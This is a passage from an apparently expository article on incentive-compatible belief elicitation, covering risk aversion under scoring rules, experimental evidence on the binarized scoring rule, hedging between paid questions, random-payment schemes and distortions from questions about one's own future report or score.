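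The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Its reports were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with the crossover near 50%, as risk aversion predicts. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary, and its reports were even closer to 50%. A third group saw the same large amounts but knew they were imaginary and that everyone would get a flat 3,000 francs. On average, this group's reports were nearer the true probabilities than the control group's, but they were noisier, and its students more often ranked a less likely event above a more likely one.

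Two other groups received a bonus if the event happened, on top of the control group's payments. If people are risk averse, a bonus of 2,000 francs should push reports below the true probability for every event with a probability above 25%, and a bonus of 8,000 francs should do so for every event. Both bonuses lowered the reports for likely events, the larger one by more, but neither had as much effect as the theory predicted, so the students seem to have insured themselves only partly.

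The experiment also revealed a bias that the theory doesn't explain. The events came in three sets with identical probabilities. In the simplest set, the dice gave a number between 1 and 100. In another, the students had to use the sum of the dice, and in the last, a coin toss decided which of two events would count. Reports were furthest from the truth for the sums and closest for the simple numbers, although the payments were the same. In 2009, Offerman and colleagues proposed a correction in which the experimenter first observes a person's reports on known probabilities and then uses them to adjust that person's reports on other questions. Armantier and Treich point out that the adjustment would therefore depend on which known probabilities the experimenter had used.

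### Paying with chances of a prize

The questioner can make risk aversion irrelevant by rewarding Ana with chances of winning a fixed prize. She either wins the prize or gets nothing, so her expected utility depends only on her chance of winning, however risk-averse she is. She still has to prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

Karni's 2009 mechanism applies this idea to the random-price bet. Ana gets either a ticket that wins the prize if it rains or, instead of the cash, a chance of winning the prize equal to the random price. Her chances of winning match her expected payments in the cash version, so an honest report is still best. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli call this the matching-probabilities method in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (2020), and trace it back through several versions to a 1961 paper by Smith.

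Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule, published in 2013, does the same with the quadratic rule, making Ana's quadratic score her chance of winning. The questioner can do this without mentioning squares by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. Ana wins if it rains and her report is above the smaller number, or if it stays dry and her report is below the larger one.

Neither mechanism removes the effect of an outside stake. Suppose Ana has €1 in her purse, her friend owes her another €1 if it rains, and the prize is €1. Winning takes her from €2 to €3 if it rains and from €1 to €2 if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, the prize adds 0.41 to her utility in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so if her credence in rain is 50%, her best report is 0.41/(0.41 + 0.69), or 37%, under either mechanism. Armantier and Treich note that the method works in theory if the outside stakes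 also take the form of chances at the prize. An experimenter might arrange this in a laboratory, but nobody can do it for a person's house or pension.

### What people do when they see the incentives

By 2022 the binarized rule was popular among experimental economists. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it with a question whose honest answer they knew. They showed University of Pittsburgh undergraduates a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance that the computer would select the red one, such as 3 in 10, and then asked them for that chance. An accurate answer gave the best chance of winning $8. Each student answered this question ten times with various urns, and about 60 students took part in each version of the experiment.

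All the students learned that accurate reporting would maximise their chance of winning, but what else they learned depended on the version. A false report here is any answer other than the number the students had just seen.

| Version | Further information about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Chance of winning for each possible report, given either urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
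| Calculator | The same, with a tool for working out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description | How the random draws decide the prize, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No Information | None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the full incentives therefore gave false reports about twice as often as those who saw none. Their false reports tended towards 50%, a tendency that disappeared in the No Information version. Another group started without figures on the incentives but saw after each round the chance of winning their answers had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

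The table of incentives shows why a student might report a probability closer to 50% than she believes. If she knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80%, she will win with a probability of 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. If she reports 70%, these become 91% and 51%. Her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%, which costs her 8 cents on average, while her chance of winning if the urn is blue rises much more. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. The students' choices between gambles and sure amounts didn't predict who would misreport, even though misreporting looks like risk aversion.

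Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports in the Information version, on questions where the chance wasn't 50%, came from the task itself, since they also occurred without any figures. They attribute another 25% to trouble combining the two chances, which the calculator fixed, and the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. As a check, they offered 162 people the pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance, and their choices again leaned towards pairs with similar chances in both cases.

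Knowing the incentives didn't help the students with a harder question either, though it did less damage there. They had to revise their answers after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn, a task where payment might do more good than when they only had to repeat a number. Reports more than 15 points from the correct revision made up 33% of the total in the Information version and 25% to 28% in most of the others.

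The bias can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants were not shown figures for the incentives, men put their chance of coming first in a four-person group 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the figures shown, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and differences in confidence no longer seemed to explain who competed.

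The problem seems to affect other methods too. In an online test of the ordinary quadratic rule, Danz and colleagues found that 39.2% of reports on questions where the chance wasn't 50% were false when participants had information about the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. Sun (2022) reports in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that revealing the incentives of the random-price method also increased false reports, and attributes the increase to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

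### Betting on oneself

Unlike the urn questions, some questions are about people's own abilities, and people may then like or dislike the bet itself. Benoît and colleagues asked subjects how likely they were to have placed in the top half on a task. Under the matching-probabilities method, a higher report makes it more likely that a subject's prize will depend on her own performance rather than on a random draw. Psychologists have long argued that people prefer bets on their own performance, and call this a preference for control.

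The experimenters compared this method with one in which subjects effectively chose between betting on their performance on one task and on another. Both options were bets on themselves, so the preference for control had much less influence. The usual method had inflated reports by 18%. Under the new method, the average reported chance of placing in the top half was 54%, close to the 50% that a group with accurate beliefs would average. At least 68% of what a researcher would normally have measured as overconfidence came from motives other than money.

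The paper explains the 18% inflation with a model in which a prize is worth 1 to a subject if she wins it in a random draw and 1 + c if she wins it through her own performance. If her credence is p, her best report is (1 + c)p, as long as this is below 1. An inflation of 18% therefore means that winning through her own performance makes the prize worth 18% more to her, and a subject with a credence of 50% will report 59%.

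In a second experiment, subjects liked betting that they had done well but disliked betting that they had done badly, so the preference doesn't extend to every bet on oneself. The binarized rule pays out in both cases, so both feelings affect the reports. Ana has no such feelings about rain, but she might have them about the accuracy of her forecasts.

### Simple or unpaid questions

Given these distortions, the questioner might do better not to pay for accuracy at all, an option Armantier and Treich think worth considering. An unpaid question is simple and gives the respondent no reason to hedge, and in their experiment the group with imaginary payments gave less biased answers. They recommend unpaid questions to researchers who prefer noise to bias, since a large enough sample reduces only the noise.

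Unpaid answers have their own bias. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, describes an excess of answers of exactly 50% as a robust finding in economic surveys, and suggests that some of these answers carry no information. Taking them at face value distorts any average. Danz and colleagues criticize the binarized rule, but they also cite several experiments in which paid questions outperformed unpaid ones. Their own No Information group isn't evidence for unpaid questions, because those students knew that $8 was at stake and that accuracy would help them win it.

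Danz and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to pay for accuracy and tell respondents that honesty is in their interest, without giving the figures. In a 2011 experiment described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), such an assurance produced more accurate reports than proper scoring did. But this works only if respondents trust the questioner. With the binarized rule, the assurance is at least true for anyone who wants the best chance of the prize. Danz and colleagues are still uneasy about the compromise, because incentives are meant to lead people towards the truth, and this one works best when respondents don't see the figures.

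Another option is to ask an easier question. *Simple Belief Elicitation* (Schlag and Tremewan 2020) compares Karni's mechanism with a method that asks how many of 20 other participants will choose a certain option and pays a prize only if the guess is exactly right. If a person guesses 12, her credence that any given participant will choose the option lies between 12/21 and 13/21, assuming she treats the 20 choices as independent. Her attitude to risk has no effect because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

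In a game where each player had to predict the others' choices, 27% of the 84 subjects using Karni's mechanism gave a probability of exactly 50%, compared with 5% of the 84 who used a simpler method, guessing a number. The simpler method took an average of 56 seconds, compared with 162 for Karni's mechanism, and subjects rated their understanding of it at 6.7 out of 7, compared with 5.7. Under Karni's mechanism, 45% of those who got every question wrong on a short reasoning test answered 50%, twice the rate among everyone else, which suggests that many of these answers came from confusion. But the simpler method didn't bring average beliefs closer to what the other players did, and it works only when there are many similar events to count.

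For a single event, Danz and colleagues suggest asking only for as much precision as the research requires. If a theory predicts that someone will change her behaviour once her credence passes 30%, the experimenter can ask whether it is above or below 30%. If her credence is well away from that cutoff, a wrong answer can cost her far more than the 8 cents she loses by saying 70% instead of 80%. However, the experimenter won't learn whether a credence above the cutoff is 35% or 95%.

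## Hedging between questions whose payments are added together

Suppose the questioner asks Ana how likely rain is tomorrow and how likely the river path is to flood, and pays her under the quadratic rule for each answer. If she is risk-neutral, honest answers maximize her expected payment on each question and in total. If she is risk-averse, she may misreport one probability to offset a possible low payment on the other question.

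### When each question can stand alone

A risk-neutral Ana cares only about her expected total, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Write p₁ and p₂ for her credences in rain and in a flood, and r₁ and r₂ for her reports. Her expected total is

[1 − p₁(1 − p₁) − (r₁ − p₁)²] + [1 − p₂(1 − p₂) − (r₂ − p₂)²].

Each report appears in only one bracket, so her best report is p₁ for rain and p₂ for the path, regardless of what she reports on the other question. The same argument works for any number of questions and any mixture of strictly proper rules.

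The expected value of Ana's total payment is the sum of the expected values of her two payments, even if the events are closely related, as when rain makes a flood far more likely. The relation affects only how much her total varies, which doesn't matter to a risk-neutral person.

The argument requires the questioner to add the payments. If the questioner paid only for the better of the two answers, Ana would want answers that pay well in different kinds of weather. The argument also requires that no answer affect an outcome that determines another answer's payment. This condition fails when Ana predicts what she will say tonight, so even a risk-neutral Ana might misreport in that case.

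### A risk-averse respondent and two related events

Ana is 70% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that the path will flood. The path can flood only if it rains, so she assigns 50% to rain with a flood, 20% to rain without a flood and 30% to no rain. If she were asked only about the flood, she would report 50% no matter how risk-averse she was.

But suppose she has already reported 70% for rain, which will pay her 91 cents on a wet day and 51 cents on a dry one. If her utility is the logarithm of her total payment, she now chooses her report r about the path to maximise

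0.5 ln[0.91 + 1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 ln[0.91 + 1 − r²] + 0.3 ln[0.51 + 1 − r²].

Her best report is about 47%. She earns least if it stays dry, and the lower report raises her total in that case from €1.26 to €1.29. In return, she gets 3 cents less if the path floods. The hedge lowers her expected total by only a tenth of a cent. If the earlier question had been about a football match abroad, which is unrelated to whether the path floods, she would have stayed at 50%. If she can choose both answers together, she reports 66% for rain and 47% for the path.

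A simpler model shows what determines the size of the hedge. Suppose Ana values a gamble at its average payoff minus λ/2 times its variance, so that λ measures how much she dislikes risk. Let C be the probability that both events happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. This is the covariance of the events, and it is zero if they are unrelated. Her best report about the path then satisfies

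r₂ − p₂ = −λ[(2r₂ − 1)p₂(1 − p₂) + (2r₁ − 1)C].

The term with p₂(1 − p₂) is the pull towards 50% that affects even a single question. The term with C is the hedge, which grows as the events become more strongly related and as the rain report moves away from 50%. A rain report of 50% pays the same whether or not it rains, so she has nothing to hedge. For rain and the flood, C is 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.15, so she lowers her answer. If the events tended to exclude each other, C would be negative and she would raise it.

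### A game in which nobody seemed to hedge

In economic experiments, the payment that subjects might insure usually comes from a decision. Blanco and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn money only if their choices match. Suppose a match pays €10, and correctly guessing the other player's choice pays another €10. A player who chooses A and guesses B gets €10 for certain. If she chooses A and guesses A, she gets €20 or nothing. If her utility is the square root of her payment, she will prefer the certain €10 unless she is at least 71% sure of what the other player will do. Someone who thinks A is 60% likely may therefore choose A and guess B, or guess A and choose B, so neither her guess nor her choice is a reliable sign of what she believes.

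To test whether people do this, Blanco and colleagues ran an experiment with 60 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, reported in a 2008 discussion paper. The students played a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first mover can defect, which ends the game with 10 points for each player, or cooperate. If she cooperates, the second mover can cooperate, which gives each of them 14 points, or defect, which gives him 17 and her 7. A risk-neutral first mover who wants only points should cooperate if she thinks the second mover is at least 43% likely to do so.

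The students sat in groups of ten. Each first decided what to do as a second mover, then guessed how many of the other nine had chosen to cooperate in that role, and finally decided what to do as a first mover. An exact guess earned 15 points, and wrong guesses earned less, according to a quadratic penalty. The experimenters paid 30 students for both the game and the guess, at 50 pence a point. They paid the other 30 for only one of the two, chosen at random, at £1 a point.

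A student who cooperates as first mover does badly if few of the others cooperate. If she is paid for both tasks, she can insure herself by guessing that few will. If students hedge, then, those paid for both tasks should cooperate more often, or the cooperators among them should make lower guesses, or both. But 16 of the 30 students paid for both tasks cooperated, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for one. The cooperators' guesses averaged 6.13 out of 9 in the first group and 6.18 in the second. No student paid for both tasks cooperated after making a guess so low that defection would have been the better choice.

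According to the published version of the study by Blanco and colleagues, 8 of the 30 students paid for both the game and the guess wrote afterwards that they had made their guess less extreme to be safe. Risk aversion is known to have this effect even on a single question. No student described using the guess to insure against a bad result in the game.

These averages come from only 33 people, whose guesses varied enough that the true difference could be as large as about one person out of nine. The incentive to hedge was also weak, because a moderately risk-averse student would hedge only if her beliefs lay in a narrow range.

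Blanco and colleagues tried to make hedging more natural with an investment version for 38 people. Each of nine imaginary stocks had an independent 51% chance of doing well. Participants could take a certain 10 points or invest in one stock drawn at random, which paid 14 points if it did well and 7 if it did poorly. They then guessed how many of the nine would do well. Guessing five had the highest expected payment, but an investor who wanted insurance should have guessed four. Only 2 of the 25 investors guessed four. These two were probably making a mistake rather than hedging, because four other investors guessed six, which doesn't work as a hedge, and 4 of the 13 people who hadn't invested also guessed four.

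Hedging by guessing four instead of five lowered an investor's expected earnings by less than 2 pence, but it also provided little insurance. It reduced the standard deviation of her total only from about £1.81 to £1.73, so a sensible investor might not have bothered. The 2008 paper nevertheless concluded that hedging was unlikely to matter much in simple one-shot experiments, even when the opportunity to hedge was easier to see. It made exceptions for much larger payments, more sophisticated subjects, and repeated games with feedback.

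### A game that made hedging obvious

For the 2010 version of their paper, Blanco and colleagues added experiments in Copenhagen with a game in which hedging was easier to see and more valuable. Two players each choose X or Y. If their choices differ, the one who chose X gets 16 points and the other gets 14, and if they match, both get nothing. Each player also guesses the other's choice and says how sure she is on a five-step scale. A guess with full certainty pays 15 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a weak guess pays 7 or 4. This linear rule rewards exaggeration, but the experimenters wanted strong guesses, which made hedging easier to detect.

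A player who chooses X and guesses X with full certainty gets 15 or 16 points, worth about $18, whatever the other player does. If she chooses X and guesses Y with full certainty, she gets either 31 points (about $36) or nothing. If she thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either letter, both strategies pay 15.5 points on average, so hedging reduces her risk without lowering her expected payoff.

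The experimenters again paid some students for both tasks and others for one chosen at random. The table combines two random-payment groups, whose results were very similar. One of these groups had read an extra paragraph explaining that a good result in one task couldn't make up for a bad one in the other.

| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 74 |
| Chose and guessed the same letter | 16 (40%) | 26 (35%) |
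| Did so with full certainty | 13 (33%) | 12 (16%) |
| Explained the hedge afterwards | 15 (38%) | 2 (3%) |
| Both of the last two | 11 (28%) | 0 |

Hedging-type answers, those with the same letter and full certainty, were twice as common when both tasks paid. This difference alone is fairly weak evidence, since one this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The written explanations are more convincing. Of the 13 students who gave hedging-type answers when both tasks paid, 11 described the logic of the hedge, compared with none of the 12 who gave such answers under random payment.

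Four students understood the hedge but didn't use it. Some students explained the opportunity but said they would rather take the risk. Others thought the hedge was so obvious that most people would choose X and guess X, so they chose Y and confidently guessed X, hoping for 29 points. The payment for guesses still changed what these students expected and did, but an experimenter looking only for hedging-type answers would miss this effect. In an extreme case, everyone might decide not to hedge because they expect everyone else to hedge.

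Small changes to the task made a large difference. When students only had to name a letter, without saying how certain they were, their answers were almost the same under both payment schemes, although some again said they had hedged. When the experimenters added a safe guess to this simpler task, hedging almost disappeared. Many students took the safe guess, even though they would have done better by hedging, according to a standard model of risk aversion. They may have stopped looking for other ways to reduce their risk once they found an easy one.

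The published paper therefore changed the conclusion. The evidence suggests that hedging is a problem mainly when the incentive is strong and people can easily see how to hedge. Blanco and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair, who asked traders in an experimental market and observers with no money in it to predict prices. The two groups were about equally accurate, which fits the view that people often overlook complicated hedges.

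### A bet on the same event

The simplest hedge combines a report about an event with a bet on it. Suppose Ana has reported 70% for rain and can also bet on rain at even odds. If she lowers her report by one point, she gets about 0.6 cents less if it rains and 1.4 cents more if it stays dry. Betting one more cent on rain gets her 1 cent more if it rains and 1 cent less if it stays dry. Doing both earns her about 0.4 cents more whether or not it rains.

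She can keep doing this until her report reaches 50% or she has no money left to bet. At 50%, the report and the bet exchange dry-day money for wet-day money at the same rate, so she can't gain for certain by trading one against the other. If she wants to bet some of her money but not all of it, she will therefore report 50% whatever her credence is. Armantier and Treich prove the general result. If a winning bet earns k times the amount staked, everyone who bets an intermediate amount reports 1/(1 + k). The condition for the best bet is

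pk·u′(W) = (1 − p)u′(L),

where u′(W) and u′(L) are the values of an extra cent if the event happens and if it doesn't. The condition for the best report r is

p(1 − r)u′(W) = (1 − p)r·u′(L).

Dividing one condition by the other removes the credence p and the utility function and leaves r = 1/(1 + k). The report then reveals the odds the bookmaker offered, and the questioner can learn about the person's credence only from the size of the bet. If the person is confident enough to bet everything, or doubtful enough to bet nothing, her report again rises with her credence. A risk-neutral Ana with a credence of 70% would bet all she could at even odds, so she could not make the trade and would report honestly.

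Armantier and Treich tested this with two more groups of 41 students in Ouagadougou, using the same 30 dice events as their control group. For each event, a student received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it that the event would happen. A winning bet returned twice the stake in one group and four times in the other. The theory therefore predicts that students who bet some but not all of the money will report 50% for every event in the first group and 25% in the second. The scoring rule paid up to 4,000 francs, as before.

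The next table gives the estimates for the simplest events. The crossing point is the probability at which reports were correct on average. The slope is how many points reports rose at the crossing point for each one-point rise in the true probability, and would be 1 for honest reports.

| Group | Predicted crossing point | Estimated crossing point | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 50% | 48.0% | 0.74 |
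| Bet returns double | 50% | 49.3% | 0.54 |
| Bet returns four times the stake | 25% | 40.2% | 0.50 |

Students who could bet gave reports that were less responsive to the true probability. Those with the better odds tended to bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than the control group did, as someone using the scoring rule as insurance would. But students appear to have hedged only in part. The slopes were far from zero, and the crossing point with the better odds was well above 25%. Students also bet something on unlikely events and kept something back on likely ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

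This is clearer evidence of hedging than the prisoner's dilemma experiment provided. The bet and the report depended on exactly the same event, the possible winnings were large for the students, and each student made the decision 30 times. Any of these differences might explain the result.

### Paying for one question at random

The students in Ouagadougou knew that the experimenters would pay for only one of the 30 events, but they could still hedge, because the experimenters paid for both the report and the bet on the event they drew. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to draw either the report or the bet and pay only for that one.

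Blanco and colleagues used such a draw in their random-payment groups. If a coin toss decides whether Ana gets her payment for the rain question or for the path question, her expected utility is

½ E[u(payment for rain)] + ½ E[u(payment for the path)].

Each report appears in only one term, so she can treat the questions separately even if she is risk-averse. With logarithmic utility, she again reports 50% for the path. She reports 62% for rain, as she would if it were the only question, because the draw doesn't remove the risk within a question. A questioner who also wants to prevent that bias can pay in chances of winning a prize.

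This formula assumes that Ana maximises expected utility, but the method also works under a weaker assumption. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) assume only that people respect dominance, which means that Ana must prefer any change that gives her something she likes better under one result of the draw and nothing worse under any other. Giving her preferred answer about the path improves what she gets if the draw selects the path and makes no difference if it selects rain. They prove that, if nothing else is assumed about preferences, paying for one randomly chosen question is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme.

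Paying for every question requires a different assumption, which Azrieli and colleagues call "no complementarities at the top". It means that a person's favourite options from each question together make up their favourite bundle. In an example from Ohio State University, someone prefers an apple to a left shoe and a banana to a right shoe, but prefers the pair of shoes to the two pieces of fruit. If she gets everything she chooses, she will choose the shoes, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that she likes a single shoe better than an apple. Ana's reports about rain and the path are complementary in a similar way, because one can pay well when the other pays badly.

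Some people seem to violate the dominance assumption. In the Copenhagen game, four students under random payment understood the rules but still chose and guessed the same letter, and another six did so in related versions. They wanted to be sure of getting one task right, which would give them a known 50% chance of winning something in the draw. A student who thinks the other player is 60% likely to choose X would have a 60% chance of winning if she chose Y and guessed X. Choosing X instead makes her worse off if the draw selects the game and no better off if it selects the guess. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these students disliked relying on a probability they weren't sure of, which economists call ambiguity aversion, but didn't measure this separately.

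How the experimenter presents the questions can also matter. A random-price bet presented as a list already uses random payment, since the questioner carries out the choice in only one row. *Separated Decisions* reports that random payment became incentive-compatible again when the rows appeared in random order on separate screens. It also found that people then switched back and forth between the options more often, and attributes this inconsistency to their actual preferences.

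Random payment also weakens the incentive for each answer. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum of €1, a report 10 percentage points away from Ana's credence costs her 1 cent on average if the questioner always pays for that question. If the questioner pays for only one question out of 30, it costs her a thirtieth of a cent. The questioner can compensate by multiplying the payments by 30, much as the London experimenters doubled the value of a point when they paid for one task out of two. But larger payments may push the report on each question closer to 50%, as they did in Ouagadougou.

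The dilution may not matter much in practice. Blanco and colleagues cite a survey by Beattie and Loomes that found no significant effect in experiments on choices between lotteries. That finding may not carry over to eliciting credences, because people may need more encouragement to think carefully about a probability than to pick a lottery they like. In 2010, Armantier and Treich considered random payment promising but mostly unproven in practice.

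### Weaker links and smaller payments

Experimenters who pay for both tasks can weaken the relation between them by asking about the average behaviour of a whole group, or about a different player from the one the subject faces in the game. Both methods reduce the covariance C and therefore the value of hedging. However, if a subject thinks that people are much alike, evidence about one player is also evidence about the others. In the extreme case given by Blanco and colleagues, she believes that either everyone will choose A or everyone will choose B, so a guess about a stranger insures her just as well as a guess about her partner. Other researchers measure the hedging and correct for it. *Belief updating*, an experiment on how people respond to good and bad news about money, does this in both its design and its statistical analysis.

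An older and more common practice is to pay much less for beliefs than for the main decision. Blanco and colleagues say this may reduce the bias but can't remove it.

Making the payment for a correct guess small protects the decision from hedging more than it protects the report. Suppose that matching choices pay €10, and the payment for a correct guess is reduced from €10 to €1. A player with square-root utility who thinks the other player is 60% likely to choose A will now choose A herself, because €1 isn't enough to compensate her for a worse choice. But she will still guess that the other player will choose B. A correct guess of B adds 1 to her utility, because she would otherwise have nothing, while a correct guess of A adds only 0.15, because she already has €10. Guessing B therefore adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to her expected utility, and guessing A adds only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

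In this example, the smaller payment makes the guess less reliable. With €10 for a correct guess, the player stops hedging once she is 71% sure of the other player's choice, and with €1 she has to be 87% sure. These figures assume she has no other money. If she also has €10 in her pocket, she stops hedging at 57% with the larger payment and at 58% with the smaller one. Reducing the payment still doesn't help, because it lowers both the cost of a false guess and the value of the insurance.

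A small payment may still discourage hedging if people think working out how to hedge isn't worth the gain. But they may also decide that the question isn't worth much thought. Blanco and colleagues object to small payments for this reason, since payment is meant to make people answer carefully. Paying nothing for the guess removes the financial reason to hedge, but they suspect that some subjects would still choose one letter and guess the other way just to be right about something.

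## Questions about one's own credence and how they distort the first answer

If Ana is risk-neutral, she has no reason to hedge between the rain and the river path, because her report about the rain doesn't affect whether the path floods. But when the questioner bets with her about her own credence, her report has to settle the bet, because nobody can observe a credence. She controls that report, so she may earn more on average by misreporting, even if she is risk-neutral.

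### Five questions and what settles them

Writers on elicitation use "second-order" for several questions that sound alike. Suppose Ana has a friend, Ben, who also forecasts the weather.

| Question to Ana | What settles a bet on it | Can Ana change that? |
|---|---|---|
| What probability does Ben give rain? | Ben's report | No |
| What probability will you give rain tonight? | Her own report tonight | Yes |
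| What Brier score will your rain forecast get? | The weather and her own report | Yes |
| How likely is each possible share of red balls in this urn? | A count of the balls, if someone can open the urn | No |
| Is your quiz answer right? | The fact in question | Not once she has answered |

In *First- and second-order subjective expectations in strategic decision-making*, Manski and Neri (2013) asked a question like the one about Ben in a game where one player hides $10 in one of two boxes and the other looks for it. The hider stated how likely it was that the seeker's probability for a given box lay in each of six ranges, such as 20% to 50%, and was paid according to a quadratic rule. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2018) explains that this works because the hider can't manipulate the seeker's report, so to the hider it is a fact about the world, like the weather.

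These answers weren't very informative, even though the incentives were sound. Among players whose stated beliefs favored one box over the other, 81% of choices were the best ones given what the player expected the opponent to do. Only 57% were the best given what the player thought the opponent believed, compared with the 50% that random answers would have produced.

The question about the quiz is an ordinary first-order question. If Ana has answered that Canberra is the capital of Australia, her credence that she is right is her credence that Canberra is the capital, and an atlas settles the bet. She can exploit the question only if she knows in advance that she will be paid for her confidence but not for her answer. She could then answer "Paris" and state with certainty that she is wrong. Paying her the same amount for a right answer removes this incentive.

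The safe questions all have scores that do not depend on Ana's rain report. Let r be that report, q her answer to the other question, and S and B her expected scores on the two. If the other question is about Ben, her expected total is S(r) + B(q), and she can choose r and q separately, as she did with the rain and the river path. If it is about her own report, the total is S(r) + B(q, r), and she can sometimes raise it by accepting a lower S in return for a higher B.

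The same problem arises whenever a respondent can influence the event she is betting on. An employee who bets that her company will miss a deadline has a reason to work slowly. But she has to change how she works to influence the outcome, whereas Ana only has to state a different number.

### Predicting one's own later report

If Ana is now 60% confident of rain, the credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average 60%. If they averaged 70%, she would already have reason to raise her credence. Since her current credence already gives us the average, we learn more by asking for the whole distribution.

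Chambers and Lambert give the example of students about to take a pass-fail test. Two students may both put their chance of passing at 50%, although one expects to be just as unsure afterwards and the other expects to know the result by the end of the test. An experimenter who asks only for the chance of passing, before and after the test, won't learn of this difference in advance. If she also elicited the full distribution over their later credences, she could check whether people foresee how much they will learn, or whether they expect to learn of their successes more readily than of their failures.

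The difficulty is in paying for the answer. Suppose that yesterday Ana's credence in rain was 60%, and she predicted that today she would report 60%. A new weather forecast has since raised her credence to 80%. The questioner charges her the Brier score of today's report, in euros, and also the squared difference between today's report and yesterday's prediction. If she reports r, her expected Brier score is 0.16 + (r − 0.8)². The 0.16 is beyond her control, so she minimises

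(r − 0.8)² + (r − 0.6)².

The slope of this sum is 2(r − 0.8) + 2(r − 0.6), which is zero at r = 0.7. An honest report of 80% would cost her nothing on the rain question and 4 cents on the prediction, while a report of 70% would cost her 1 cent on each.

Yesterday's prediction is still honest. If she predicts m and her credence turns out to be P, she will report the number halfway between them and lose (P − m)²/2 in total. Her expected loss is smallest when m is the expected value of her later credence, which equals her credence when she makes the prediction. So the bet distorts only the later report. The questioner sees her report move from 60% to 70% when her credence has moved to 80%, and concludes that the new forecast affected her half as much as it did.

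A questioner who was certain that Ana had worked out the incentive and followed it could undo the distortion by doubling her report and subtracting her prediction, which gives 1.4 − 0.6, or 0.8. But if Ana had ignored the incentive and honestly reported 70%, the same correction would wrongly give 80%. The students in Ouagadougou hedged only part of the way, which suggests that few respondents would follow the formula exactly.

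A bet with a fixed prize can be worse. In the opening example, Ana predicted 75% and her credence then rose to 90%. Repeating 75% costs her 0.15², or 2.25 cents, under the quadratic rule. If a correct prediction pays more than that, she will report 75%, and the questioner will learn nothing about the effect of the evening forecast.

Asking for a full distribution doesn't help either, if the questioner scores it with the standard rule, which Matheson and Winkler published in 1976. In its simplest version, the questioner takes the probability that Ana's distribution gives to a report at or below each threshold between 0 and 1, applies the quadratic penalty to each probability, and adds up the penalties. The rule is strictly proper when the respondent can't influence the number to be predicted, as with Ben's report.

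Suppose Ana thinks that her credence tonight is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%. If she states this distribution and then reports her credence honestly, she loses 6.7 cents on average on the distribution. But she could state that she is certain to report 60%, and then report 60% whatever the evening forecast says. She would lose nothing on the distribution, and on the rain question she would lose the average squared distance between her credence and 60%, which is 0.4²/12, or 1.3 cents. Once she has claimed to be certain, reporting 60% is her best choice, because each percentage point she moves away costs her a cent on the distribution and gains her less than that on the rain question. Both answers are then worthless to the questioner, to whom it looks as if Ana expected to learn nothing from the forecast and did not learn anything.

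### Predicting one's own score

Now suppose the questioner asks about the accuracy of today's forecast instead of a later one. Ana reports r for rain and also predicts the Brier score this report will get. She pays, again in euros, the Brier score plus the squared difference between that score and her prediction.

Her score will be (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. These are equal only at r = 0.5, where the score is 0.25 whatever happens, and she can predict it perfectly. The further her report is from 50%, the further apart the two possible scores are, and the more she stands to lose on the prediction. If her credence is p, her best prediction is the average of the two scores, weighted by p and 1 − p. The penalty that remains on average is the variance of the score, p(1 − p)(2r − 1)². Her expected total is therefore

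p(1 − p) + (r − p)² + p(1 − p)(2r − 1)².

Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives her best report:

r − 0.5 = (p − 0.5)/[1 + 4p(1 − p)].

With a credence of 80%, she divides 0.3 by 1.64 and reports about 68%. This lowers her expected total loss from 21.8 cents to 19.5 cents. Reporting 50% would raise it to 25 cents, because she would lose too much on the rain question. The pull is proportionally strongest near 50%, where it cuts the distance from 50% almost in half, and it weakens towards 0% and 100%. Someone with a credence of 99% still reports about 97%.

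Ana is risk-neutral here, and she moves her reports towards 50% because the questioner has offered to pay her for being predictable. A risk-averse respondent also moves towards 50%, so a questioner might attribute Ana's reports to risk aversion and switch to paying in chances of winning a prize, which wouldn't help.

Her second answer is honest, given her first. She predicts a score of about 0.174, which is what she expects from a report of 68%. An attentive questioner could catch her, because if she believed that rain was 68% likely, she would expect a score of 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.22. If r is the credence she reports and b is the score she predicts, the questioner can calculate her actual credence as (r² − b)/(2r − 1), which is 80% here. The formula fails when she reports exactly 50%, and close to 50% a small slip in either answer causes a large error in the result.

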